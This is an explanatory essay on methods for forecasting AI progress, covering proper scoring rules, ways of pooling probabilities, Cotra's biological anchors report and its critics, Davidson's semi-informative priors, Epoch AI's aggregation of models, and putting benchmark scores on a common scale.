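# Combining evidence into forecasts of AI progress, and testing whether the result is more than intuition

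## What separates a forecast from a guess

AI forecasters try to estimate how quickly artificial intelligence will improve and when it will reach particular abilities, such as doing the work of a software engineer or a research scientist. Companies, governments and safety researchers use the estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that in the space of five years, expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) had shifted from mid-century towards the near term.

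A typical forecast is "50% by 2029", meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by then. The forecaster might give ten reasons for it. A newcomer may fairly ask whether the number came from those reasons, or whether the forecaster started with the number and then found reasons to fit.

Forecasts of AI progress draw on several kinds of evidence. Some are trends, such as rising scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or growing spending on computing power. Others are recent results, such as a new model that does something its predecessors could not. A forecaster may also look at how far earlier forecasts missed and in which direction, consider the opinions of other people who have thought about the question, or break progress into components (more chips, better algorithms, AI that helps with AI research) and estimate each one. None of this evidence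 comes as a probability, so the forecaster has to decide how far to extend the trend, whether the new model is a fluke, and whose opinion to discount.

### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Calibration is the most natural check on a forecaster, and weather services have long relied on it, but it should be used together with a score.

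The best-known score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no event, write the outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier summed the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the figures in the original article run from 0 to 2, and halving them gives the modern scale.)

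Statisticians call this score "proper" because forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope as p changes is 2(p − q), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. This would not be true if the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who believed 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 70% but only 0.30 for announcing 100%.

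The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes misplaced confidence far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event occurs after a forecaster gave it 10%, the log score is 2.3; after 1%, it is 4.6; after 0%, it is infinite. The matching Brier scores are 0.81, 0.98 and 1, which differ much less. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

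Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In Brier's worked example, rain fell on three days out of ten. Someone who said "30%" every morning would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used those forecasts to decide which day to carry an umbrella. On the modern scale for Brier scores, where lower is better, that constant forecast scores 0.21. The forecasts in the example, which varied with the weather, score about 0.095.

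Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made the same point with a simulation. The computer 10,000 times drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the day's outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the state and forecast the right curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always forecast the long-run spread of all outcomes, which was a wider curve. Both passed the standard check of the time, which was whether the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Two other forecasters with built-in biases also passed. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should make their forecasts as concentrated, or "sharp", as possible while keeping them calibrated.

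For AI progress, the counterpart of "30% every morning" is a baseline, which is a simple forecast such as extending last year's trend. A more elaborate model should beat the baseline, because one that only matches it hasn't improved the forecast.

### One event, one outcome

These tools need many events, but the arrival of an AI that can replace a company's software engineers happens only once. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla put the probability that it arrives by the end of 2029 at 10%, 50% and 90%, and it arrives in 2028. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Carla's score is the best, but it would be the same if she had said 90% out of habit. Calibration compares a probability with a frequency, and the frequency for one event can only be 0% or 100%. Ben's forecast would be off by 50 percentage points whether or not the AI arrived in time, even if 50% was the right probability given the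 evidence.

The outcome is still some evidence. It was nine times likelier on Carla's view than on Ana's, which should shift some trust from Ana to Carla. The ratio between Carla and Ben is under two, which is very little evidence. A single event can count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain it would go the other way, but it can't show that a forecaster who gave a middling probability was right.

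If a calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, between 40 and 60 of them will very probably happen. A count of 75 would show that the forecaster was miscalibrated. A hundred questions about AI in the same year amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests, because most of them will go the same way if progress in general speeds up.

Sarma and colleagues, who directed language models to draft their paper's text, list two obstacles to judging forecasts of artificial general intelligence. No such forecast has resolved, so nobody has a track record, and skill at short, well-specified questions may not transfer to long, vague ones. They also cite an older analysis of 95 predictions, which found the experts' dates "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of those predictions were informal remarks about vague targets,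 however, so the finding is weaker evidence about forecasters who now publish their models and definitions.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

Anyone who consults several methods or several people has to combine their estimates into one number. If two estimates of the same event are 1% and 50%, the plain average is 25.5%. The other common rule uses odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds here are 1/99 and 1. Their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 0.1005, which converts back to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or about 9%. The choice of rule, which many readers would never notice, determines whether the combined forecast is roughly one chance in four or one in eleven.

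The plain average suits cases where one of the methods is about right but nobody knows which. Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for it on that ground and adds that the geometric rule can break the laws of probability. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. A single extreme forecast can also dominate the result. Pooling 50% with one in a billion gives about 0.003% under the geometric rule, against 25% under the average. Readers replied to Mennen that averaging log odds (the same rule in another form) had beaten averaging probabilities on resolved yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. Both sides may well be right about different situations. Well-informed forecasters who have weighed each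 other's arguments rarely say one in a billion without cause, but a model with a broken assumption may produce such a number.

Forecasts of dates usually combine methods in a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions. If one method gives a 10% chance of an event by 2029 and another gives 60%, weights of 70% and 30% yield 25%. Reversing the weights yields 45%. Unless the methods have track records, the forecaster has to choose the weights by judgement, and in this example that choice can change the answer by 20 percentage points.

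Neither rule addresses a harder problem, which is that combining two forecasts properly requires knowing what probabilities the forecasters started from and how much their evidence overlaps. Mennen imagines two experts who start at 50%, gather separate evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence of three to one against, so together they have nine to one, and the right pooled forecast is 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right pooled forecast would be 50%. If both had read the same article, it would be 25%. Similarly, ten reasons given for "50% by 2029" may all describe the same trend.

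### When intuition deserves trust

If judgement enters at every step, it matters whose judgement is good. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who studied how it succeeds in firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about this but mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has learned. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

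A fire commander's work meets both conditions, because buildings give signs before they collapse and the commander soon finds out whether a judgment was right. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein argue that stock-picking and long-term political forecasting take place in environments with practically no validity, where experience builds confidence without skill. Expertise can also be partial. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging a company but bad at judging its share price.

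AI forecasters get regular feedback on some questions and none on others. Someone who predicts benchmark scores a few months ahead gets clear answers several times a year and could plausibly develop good intuition for it. The same person has had no feedback on their sense of when AI will automate a whole research laboratory, yet that sense may feel just as solid. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence depends more on the consistency of the evidence than on its quality, so people hold judgements too firmly when their evidence is "both redundant and flimsy". A forecaster with ten reasons that agree can easily become overconfident in this way.

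Their article also bears on whether a forecaster's stated reasons produced the forecast. We cannot expect people to explain their judgments accurately. Nurses in one study could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers later drew out the cues by going through particular cases with them. So a forecaster who gives poor reasons may still know something, and a fluent explanation does not prove that the forecaster reasoned that way.

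Writing the reasoning down as a procedure can still help. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the 11 scales of a personality test. The experimenter fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's past judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time, while people shown the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A later analysis of 136 studies found mechanical prediction better than clinical judgement in 63, no different in 65 and worse in 8.

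This is probably the best argument for building a model of AI progress even when intuition supplies many of the inputs, but it has limits. The clinicians' formulas were based on hundreds of similar patients with known diagnoses. Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm needs, among other things, a body of similar cases and stable conditions, and we have neither when forecasting the date of an unprecedented event.

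### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a doubter of an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. An inductive estimate rests on past cases, as a car insurer's does, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or of anything much like it. A deductive estimate rests on a trusted theory, such as the physics that links an asteroid's size to the damage it does, but there is no such theory for AI. The third way is subjective probability, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one 2022 tournament, the optimistic and pessimistic ends of the experts' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100.

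A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, some enormously. Yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first outscore the second.

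Narayanan and Kapoor also object to careful forecasters who adjust a model's output for what the model leaves out. They say the resulting all-things-considered forecast must be a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. That seems too strong. If earlier models of the same sort have made known errors, the size of those errors is evidence about how wrong the next model might be. But somebody still has to judge whether the next model is of the same sort.

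The sceptics themselves say these objections apply much less to forecasts of capability. They call forecasting milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and write that success at it is evidence of future success. The problem of tiny probabilities mostly disappears, because these forecasts tend to lie between 10% and 90%, where hundreds of questions are enough to reveal a bias. They still worry about how the event is defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition was too narrow to matter for policy.

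The concession is safest for near-term milestones, which have earlier points on the same curve as their reference class, and weaker for more distant ones. The first AI system able to run a research programme alone, for example, has no close precedents, so a forecast of its date has to rely on a theory of how such abilities arise or on someone's intuition. The old objections apply again to forecasts like this, in a milder form.

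In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed having worked at Metaculus, points out that sceptics forecast too, since calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, made with a word that readers interpret differently. Numerical forecasts can at least be tracked over time. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, Foreign Policy ran an article arguing that Moscow probably would not invade, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera ran a piece whose headline ruled one out. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting on short-term questions with clear answers, which Narayanan and Kapoor had never disputed, but it does not show that anyone can estimate the odds of extinction.

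Hickman's better argument concerns updating. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. A worried person starts at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2%. Their planned updates show where they disagree long before any catastrophe could. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in a hundred thousand to the total, ten times the stated risk. If anything, this error supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

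### Five tests

A forecast can come true even if it rests on nothing, and excellent work doesn't guarantee that a forecast will be right. Before the date arrives, however, a reader can check whether the evidence could have changed the number. Five questions help with this check.

1. Were the inputs fixed before the forecaster saw the output? A model with a dozen adjustable inputs can reach almost any year through changes that each look reasonable. Changing an input because the answer looked absurd is sometimes sensible, but the new answer then owes something to the forecaster's prior view and is no longer independent support for it. Dated drafts and published code help to settle the matter.

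2. Does the output depend on data more than on chosen parameters? Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, and that this length doubles every six months. A target of 2,000 hours is then four years off. If the measured doubling time could be anywhere from five to seven months, the answer runs from 3.3 to 4.6 years. If the target could reasonably be anything from 160 hours to 20,000, it runs from 2.2 to 5.6. In this invented case the choice of target matters more than the measurement. Critics made a similar complaint about the curves in the AI 2027 timelines forecast.

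3. Did the forecaster say in advance what would change the forecast? Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers of the right kind: if AI systems finish software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research, the assumptions behind long timelines need revision. A forecaster who can name no such event is reporting a conviction. One who names it afterwards can fit any news to any view.

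4. Does the method beat a baseline on resolved questions? Where too few have resolved, a backtest is a partial substitute: run the method on old data only and compare its output with what then happened. It is a weaker test than a real forecast, because the person who designed the method usually knew how the story came out. Success on either also counts for more when the questions resemble the one at issue.

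5. Would another person using the method get a similar answer? If two competent people follow the same written steps and land twenty years apart, the steps did not determine the date. Agreement would not make the date right, since both could inherit the same bad assumption. For the influential models of AI timelines there is little to go on either way: Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce them.

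## Weighing analogies with the brain and evolution: the 2020 biological anchors report

In 2020 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on its staff, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) drew on biology, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Its "anchors" were quantities such as the computation a human brain performs as it grows up, and the much larger amount evolution performed in producing the brain. Cotra gave each anchor a probability and estimated when somebody could afford that much computing.

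### The anchors and their weights

Cotra's central estimate was that the brain does about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, per second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain's. In the neural networks of the time, operations per second rose in proportion to the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). That ratio implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

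The amount of training then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grew roughly as P to the power 0.8 in experiments on existing networks. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. It is a property of training, unlike the time horizons that later forecasters measure. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one learning to plan a research project might need months of experience first.

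Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for the horizon length, H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. At her median of 22 trillion examples, the total is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, 2 × 10³⁴ if it lasts a day, and 7 × 10³⁶ if it lasts a year. She therefore split this anchor into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions. When she replaced the single value for each term with a probability distribution, the medians ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP for the short version to about 10³⁸ for the long one.

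The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in about 30 years, or 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra multiplied by a thousand. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm, which performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over a billion years, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

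Cotra then adjusted the distributions directly, using evidence from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If so little were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. She therefore set the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

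| Anchor | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Machines need many more examples than people to learn a skill |
| Short horizon | 20% | Learning to predict what comes next may be most of the cost |
| Genome | 10% | Researchers are unlikely to find a genome-like design quickly |
| Medium horizon | 30% | Skills learned over hours or days look far more useful than those learned over seconds |
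| Long horizon | 15% | The remainder of an 80% total for this anchor and everything cheaper |
| Evolution | 10% | The remainder of a 90% total for all the anchors |
| None of them | 10% | Even evolution's total might not be enough |

Cotra called the split "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She could see how someone might put the 80% total closer to one third. That person would put the other two thirds of their probability on the evolution anchor or on none of the anchors working, and would get a far later date from the same biological estimates.

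### From computing power to a date

Cotra used three trends to convert the requirement into a year. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this sum would double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. If the computation required was higher than all the anchors suggested, she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century. Her best-guess settings gave a median of 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and thought any median from 2040 to 2090 was defensible.

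A stripped-down version shows how the assumptions interact. AlphaStar's figures imply about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. By 2025 the hardware price and the computation required have each halved twice, so a $1 billion run is worth about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2020's level of algorithms. After that, the three trends together multiply this quantity by eight every 2.5 years. Treat each anchor as a single number, put the medium horizon at 3 × 10³⁴, and ignore the ceilings on spending and technology. The anchors then become affordable in these years:

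| Computation required halves every | Short horizon (10³¹) | Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | Long horizon (10³⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2036 | 2045 | 2055 |
| 16 months | 2032 | 2039 | 2047 |
| 7.6 months (a threefold gain each year) | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 |

With Cotra's weights and the top row, the anchors up to and including the medium horizon hold 65% of the probability, so the median is 2045. Moving 20 percentage points from the medium horizon to the long one leaves only 45% of the probability by 2045 and pushes the median to 2055. (In the full report each anchor covers a wide range, so the median would move more smoothly.) No measurement available in 2020 could have ruled out those changed weights. Faster algorithmic progress has a similarly large effect, bringing the medium horizon forward by 12 years between the top row and the bottom one.

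### An objection to the whole method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought the problem was more fundamental than the choice of inputs. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents a series of imagined conversations, starting in 1988. That year, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would match this around 2010 and expected strong AI at about the same time. The hardware forecast was excellent, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

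Yudkowsky argued that forecasting the date requires knowing three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could chart the first, but the second is much harder to quantify, and "we know almost nothing" about the third.

Yudkowsky argues that the brain can't be used to estimate how much computation AI would need, because brains and computers use computation so differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a vast number of things at once, while a chip can carry out a billion steps a second, one after another. Someone who really understood intelligence could build it with fewer operations than a brain uses, but someone who didn't might need far more.

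Cotra's model is less exposed to this than Moravec's. It has a term for algorithmic progress, and its distribution for the computation required covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out. But even a distribution this wide can be centered on the wrong value.

Yudkowsky also suspected that such estimates always put AGI a comfortable distance in the future. In *Bio Anchors*, a paraphrase of the dispute, Open Philanthropy's side answers that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish a biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. The stable date is a fair answer to the charge that the forecast recedes as time passes. But it is a weak backtest, because nothing had happened by 2020 that could have proved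 the date wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the method on narrower grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that it had most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised, but still found it useful for setting limits. The anchors that require the most computation matter most for this purpose. Cotra thought it 90% likely that the total computation performed over evolution, or less, would suffice to develop transformative AI. If computing on anything like that scale becomes affordable before 2100, anyone who expects no transformative AI this century has to explain what would still be missing.

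Yudkowsky's essay also argues that an upper bound may hold, but that the best guess should be earlier than the bound if researchers will predictably find methods that need less compute before the brute-force route becomes affordable. That seems right. Karnofsky's defence supports the claim that transformative AI will probably come this century, but gives little support to 2052 in particular.

### The revision of 2022

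In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. She had set a lower threshold for what counts as transformative, come to think that short-horizon training might achieve more than she had assumed, and seen faster progress than she expected. Possible regulation and the enormous investments required partly offset these changes.

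Cotra attributed these changes largely to more thought and conversation, and less to events in the world. She also recalled that her probabilities in 2020 had "bounced around quite a lot" near the model's output. They may have been close to the output because she was learning from the model, or because her existing view influenced the settings she chose for it.

None of her revisions simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter on the *Two-year update* asked about this, having heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* argued for a faster rate, with a halving time of 1.3 to 2.3 years.

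### Which parameter was wrong

By 2026 there was enough data to check the trends, though not the anchors, and the blogger Scott Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, so she had roughly foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Alexander puts growth in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) at 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. Even 3.6 seems to overstate the report's forecast, since three doublings every 2.5 years come to only 2.3-fold a year.

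Cotra based the 30% mainly on a study that retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. It found that the computation needed to match the oldest one had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that benchmark.

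In the simplified table above, changing 2.5 years to the study's own 16 months brings the medium-horizon date forward by six years, and changing 16 months to the measured rate brings it forward by another six. So about half of the error came from a judgement that was in the wrong direction, and half from data that did not represent the problem.

Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". He supports this with a recalculation by John Crox, who put measured trends into a successor to Cotra's model and got a date of about 2030 instead of 2040. But the corrected growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a new estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate.

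Alexander argues that the anchors themselves hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out and a version with only the medium horizon gives nearly the same answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this kind of cancellation hides errors. Suppose an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth includes a chance that the return of Christ ends all work and a chance that aliens hand over their technology. The two might balance, but a prime minister would rightly lose faith in the rest of the forecast. The critic sees the nematodes as a similar sign that the reasoning is no longer connected to its subject.

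The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra included to show how much higher the value could be than the likelier ones, but the general point holds. The medium horizon is near the average because Cotra gave it the most weight and spread the rest around it, so their agreement is no evidence that the medium horizon is right. Contrary to Alexander's suggestion, the differences between horizons are not negligible. At Cotra's own rates, the gap between short and long is equivalent to 19 years.

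### Was the answer there first?

Readers of Alexander's essay raised a less charitable explanation. A date around 2050 may have been what a serious institution could publish in 2020, and if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, another input would have changed to keep the date respectable. A commenter under the *Contra* essay wrote that a bureaucracy can always commission a 169-page report that reaches "a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy".

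The evidence is mixed on whether the forecast was more than intuition. Cotra had only one systematic study of efficiency in modern machine learning to work from, and even without her adjustment it would have produced a date that now looks late. She also published her spreadsheets and named her weakest component, which people protecting a conclusion don't usually do. That component turned out to be the one that failed. However, the 2022 revision moved the date in the same direction as opinion around her, through changes to inputs other than the one that was most wrong. This shows that the model's inputs could be adjusted enough to produce an earlier date without any new measurement.

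Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, also took advantage of the model's flexibility, and did so openly. He reran the model and adapted the anchor weights to stand for pandemics, wars, economic shocks and unknown unknowns, which are unrelated to brains. He told readers to mostly ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. He was then using the anchors to draw a curve he already believed in. His criticism that the model was overconfident was sounder. Cotra had given fixed values to the trends in hardware prices and algorithms, so the model left out some of its most important uncertainty. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

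### A forecast that leaves out AI

One way to reduce this freedom is to use less evidence. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asked what someone should believe if all they knew about the field was when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded.

The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n attempts, all failures, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Before any attempts the rule gives 1/2, which would have been absurd for AI in 1956, the usual date for the founding of the field. Davidson generalised the rule so that the forecaster can choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is p, the chance after n failures is

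1 / (n + 1/p)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Suppose instead that p is 1 in 300 and that each calendar year is one trial. By 2020 there have been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 364. These failures have lowered the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because with p this low, a long run of failures was likely from the start.

Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the probability of at least one success in the next m years:

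m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

This gives 16/379, or about 4%, for 2020 to 2036, and 80/443, or 18%, for 2020 to 2100. With p at 1 in 100, the figure for 2036 would be 9%, and with p at 1 in 1,000 it would be 1.5%.

Davidson also tried counting trials by researcher-years and by computing used. Both have grown quickly, so recent years contain more trials, which raises the near-term probabilities. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, his overall distribution gives a probability of 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

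Two people who agree on p and on what counts as a trial must get the same answer from this rule, whereas two people setting seven weights by hand could agree on the method and still get different answers. But the answer depends almost entirely on p, and choosing p requires judging which past research efforts AI resembles. The method also ignores progress short of the goal. Davidson's numbers would have been identical if machine learning had consumed the same money and effort by 2020 and still could not recognise a cat. The result is therefore a useful initial estimate for someone who has not yet looked at AI, but it needs revising in light of what AI can already do.

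### Averaging the averages

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed both reports along with three other models and five forecasts based on judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. On average, Cotra's model received 50% and Davidson's 28%. The rest went to the other three, which modelled economic growth, the stock of research insights and the scanning of human brains. The models' weighted average forecast had a median of 2089.

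The judgement-based forecasts came from a survey of researchers, Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, and Cotra and Karnofsky as individuals. Epoch's staff weighted these by how well calibrated they expected each to be, and the combined forecast had a median of 2045. Epoch combined the models by averaging their probabilities, reasoning that each starts from different assumptions, and combined the judgement-based forecasts by averaging their odds. It warned that the models' combined date was sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling method.

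The combined forecast is sensitive to how each person weights the models. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% and Davidson's 8%, while another gave them 14% and 43%. Applied to the five models' published probabilities, the first set of weights implies about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and the second about 16%. Both people worked at the same organisation and were weighing the same models. The average, 27%, fairly summarises the office's views but adds no information about AI that these two people lacked.

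Averaging helps when forecasts err independently, because some of the errors cancel, but these forecasts overlap heavily. Cotra's model makes up half of the first average and her personal forecast makes up 17% of the second, and staff who trusted her model tended to trust her forecast too. Karnofsky drew on several of the same models. Some of the forecasts that Epoch combined with its five weights therefore already depend on Cotra's seven weights, and any error in her assumptions affects the final figure in more than one way.

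The 44-year gap between the two medians is more informative than either median, because it shows that people forecasting by judgement were not simply repeating what the models implied. Epoch inferred that they were using a good deal of information or reasoning that was in none of the models, probably about recent progress in machine learning. By early 2026 most published estimates had moved towards the judgement-based forecasts, with dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The question is not yet resolved, but this agreement among forecasters counts against treating a model as the safer choice merely because it is explicit. The exercise also had no step that could have caught the largest known error in its most trusted model, since adjusting the weights could not show staff that algorithms were improving several times faster than Cotra had assumed.

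## Turning benchmark scores into a trend that can be extended

The biological anchors report made little use of measurements of what AI systems could already do. A more direct approach is to plot those measurements over time and extend the trend. This rarely works for long with the obvious choice of data, the best score each year on a well-known benchmark.

Benchmark scores are hard to extend into a trend partly because they saturate. They can't exceed 100%, and most benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones only over a short range of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and far easier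 test. As models improve, scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Extending a straight line from the flat early part forecasts too little progress, while extending one from the steep part soon gives scores above 100%.

Benchmarks also get replaced. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was followed by MMLU-Pro, which has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six systems with scores on both. On a log-odds scale, the gap between two systems was about the same size on either test (a slope of 0.976), but in raw percentages it was 31% wider on MMLU-Pro. Neither scale is uniquely correct, so anyone who joins the two series has to choose one, and the choice affects how fast progress appears.

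Finally, once a test is on the internet, its answers may end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory. Newer models have had more chances to see the answers, so this leakage looks like progress. Writing new questions fixes the problem, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the older ones.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues dealt with saturation by using the overlap between benchmarks. If some models have taken an easy test and a medium one, and others the medium test and a hard one, it is possible to place all three tests and all the models on one scale. Their equation is

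score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, a model three units above it 95%, and a model four units above it 98%. Going from 95% to 98% therefore takes about the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%.

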